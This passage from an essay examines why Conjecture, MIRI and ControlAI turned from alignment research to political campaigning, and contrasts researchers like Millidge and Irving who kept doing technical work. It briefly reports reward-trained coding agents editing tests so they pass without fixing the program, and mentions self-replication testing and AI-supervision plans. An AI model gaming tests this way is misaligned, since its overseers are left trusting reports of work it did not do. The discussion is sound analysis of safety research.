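Politics explains the timing better. In the 2022 interview, Leahy was encouraged that he could write to Sam Altman and get a reply. He hoped the people building AI would cooperate, and he thought most of them were reasonable. A year later, Conjecture was advising the British government, and MIRI was becoming more hopeful about governments. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public warnings of 2023 had given both groups a new audience. The political explanation also fits MIRI's behaviour in 2020, when its leaders lost hope in their programme but did not campaign for a halt.

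Conjecture and MIRI are not independent cases, which weakens the evidence from their matching dates. Their leaders came from the same small social circle, read the same forum and argued with the same people. Leahy spent part of his 2022 interview explaining Yudkowsky's ideas, and believed he had shown Yudkowsky an unpublished finding from EleutherAI. Before he debated Leahy, Shah debated Yudkowsky in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Christiano, who debated Alfour, was due to answer readers' questions at the end of the same series. Akash Wasil, who moderated Leahy's debate with Shah, later co-wrote ControlAI's paper for the Bletchley summit.

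One group could have influenced the other, or both could have absorbed the same ideas from their friends. The two groups are also a biased sample for studying why labs turn to campaigning, since both did. A fair test would start with every alignment organisation that existed in 2022 and count how many stayed in research.

Temperament may help explain who turned to campaigning. Leahy said in 2022 that EleutherAI had tried to make alignment a respectable subject among machine-learning researchers, so he was persuading people before Conjecture existed. He later wrote that building a company, raising money and debating people had taught him more than he could have learned from reading and thinking in the same time. MIRI had also spent about six years building a community before it concentrated on mathematics. But the founders of Conjecture and MIRI mainly addressed other researchers and people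 interested in the subject, and they chose to start with research when they could have founded political campaigns.

The explanation that best fits the record is that the leaders had long doubted research would finish in time, their own research then disappointed them, and in 2023 politics began to look like a usable alternative. Conjecture's trouble with products probably affected when Leahy left, but it had much less effect on what he wanted governments to do.

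### Researchers who made a different choice

Several Conjecture researchers saw the weaknesses of its research at least as closely as Leahy did and kept doing technical work. Sid Black, the third co-founder, went to the UK's AI Security Institute, where he worked on testing whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers. Lee Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company.

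Beren Millidge, who worked with Sharkey on sparse autoencoders, helped start Apollo and then co-founded Zyphra, an AI company in California that had grown to about 50 people by early 2026. At that time, he wrote that AGI was only a few breakthroughs away, though he could not predict when they would come. He also thought developers could align current language models fairly easily.

Millidge considered agents trained by reward somewhat harder to align. They often find a way to score well without doing the task, as when a coding agent edits a test instead of fixing the program. He was still optimistic because this fault also makes the agents less useful, which gives companies a reason to fix it. He worried more about future systems that would keep learning after release, since developers could not test them thoroughly beforehand. He disagreed with Leahy mainly about how hard alignment is, which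 suggests that believing in rapid progress is not enough to turn a researcher into a campaigner.

The split at Conjecture also roughly follows people's skills. Black, Sharkey and Millidge ran experiments and kept doing so, while Miotti had already worked on policy. Similarly, MIRI's agent foundations team left after the turn instead of becoming lobbyists. These are very few people, but a change of strategy at the top may change an organization's staff more than it changes anyone's mind.

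Geoffrey Irving's case is harder to explain, because many of his beliefs are close to Leahy's. He worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, though he allowed that it could take 10 to 20. He wanted governments to slow AI down immediately. Yet he had just co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research.

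Irving thought the AI companies' plans might work but saw no strong argument that they would. The companies train models to have good characters, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and watch for bad behaviour. All their evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and he expects a major change once models surpass their supervisors. At DeepMind he had worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions without racism. When his team also taught it to write poetry, that training did not carry over, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

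Resolution will use mathematics and small experiments to study problems that should appear only once AI exceeds human ability. Its work can be useful without providing a complete solution. If its researchers show that a method the companies rely on is bound to fail, the companies could drop it, and governments would have a better reason to slow AI development. Irving's plan uses research to help make the case for a slowdown, whereas Leahy wants a ban before the research begins.

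Leahy's essay poses less of a problem for Resolution than for a company training a leading model, since small experiments are unlikely to produce a superintelligence by accident. But a good theory of how powerful systems learn could also help a careless developer. Irving admitted in *Reflections on AISI*, written when he was about to leave the institute, that none of his planned approaches was very likely to work. He wanted to try several of them, and Leahy had similarly wanted to try many approaches in 2022.

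Irving and ControlAI also differ on how a slowdown might happen. Irving thinks fewer than ten people, including company heads and political leaders, could substantially slow AI if they agreed to. ControlAI wants whole societies to know about extinction risk. Someone who shares Irving's view can more easily leave public campaigning to others.

Irving's choice shows that a person can expect superintelligence soon, distrust the companies' plans and want governments to intervene, and still continue doing research. Similarly, about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government in 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

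### What investors, companies and donors reward

Irving suggested that safety staff at AI companies may be more hopeful than he is partly because more worried colleagues leave. He compared this to evaporative cooling, in which the fastest molecules leave a liquid and the rest are cooler on average. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, half of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and half at 60%. Their average is 40%. If 25 of the more worried researchers leave, the average falls to about 33%, though nobody has changed their mind. A campaign group that hired those 25 would look unusually pessimistic for the same reason. This kind of sorting may partly explain the results of Conjecture's staff survey.

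Working for a company can also change what researchers consider important. At DeepMind, Irving believed most of the safety research he wanted to do needed a developer's models and computing power. He later called this "a bad take" and attributed it partly to groupthink. Some work does need that access, but he thought people inside companies too easily mistook that work for the most important work.

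Investors put pressure on Conjecture in a different way, because the company needed products that sold. The founders controlled the votes, so they could call for a ban without asking permission, but they could not make customers pay for cognitive emulation.

Investors reward ordinary AI companies more readily. Millidge wrote that Zyphra received an acquisition offer worth at least $10 million after only a year and a half. The founders turned it down, although it would have made them financially secure for life. A part-owner of such a company has a financial reason to believe that developers can align its products, but Millidge held much the same view of language models before he founded Zyphra.

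Campaigners have incentives too. ControlAI depends on donors and judges its progress partly by counting signatures, and it can raise that count by asking for less.

ControlAI has not always followed this incentive. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a ban on new American data centres, although local opposition was growing and ControlAI could probably have gained allies by joining it.

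An organisation that exists to stop superintelligence also has little reason to announce that alignment has become easy. Leahy has said that even a real solution to alignment would lower the risk only modestly. He may be sincere, but on that view good research results would hardly weaken the case for his campaign. Donors could judge this more easily if ControlAI said in advance which results would lead it to soften its demand. MIRI has come closer to doing so, since the treaty by Scher and colleagues includes conditions for ending the restrictions.
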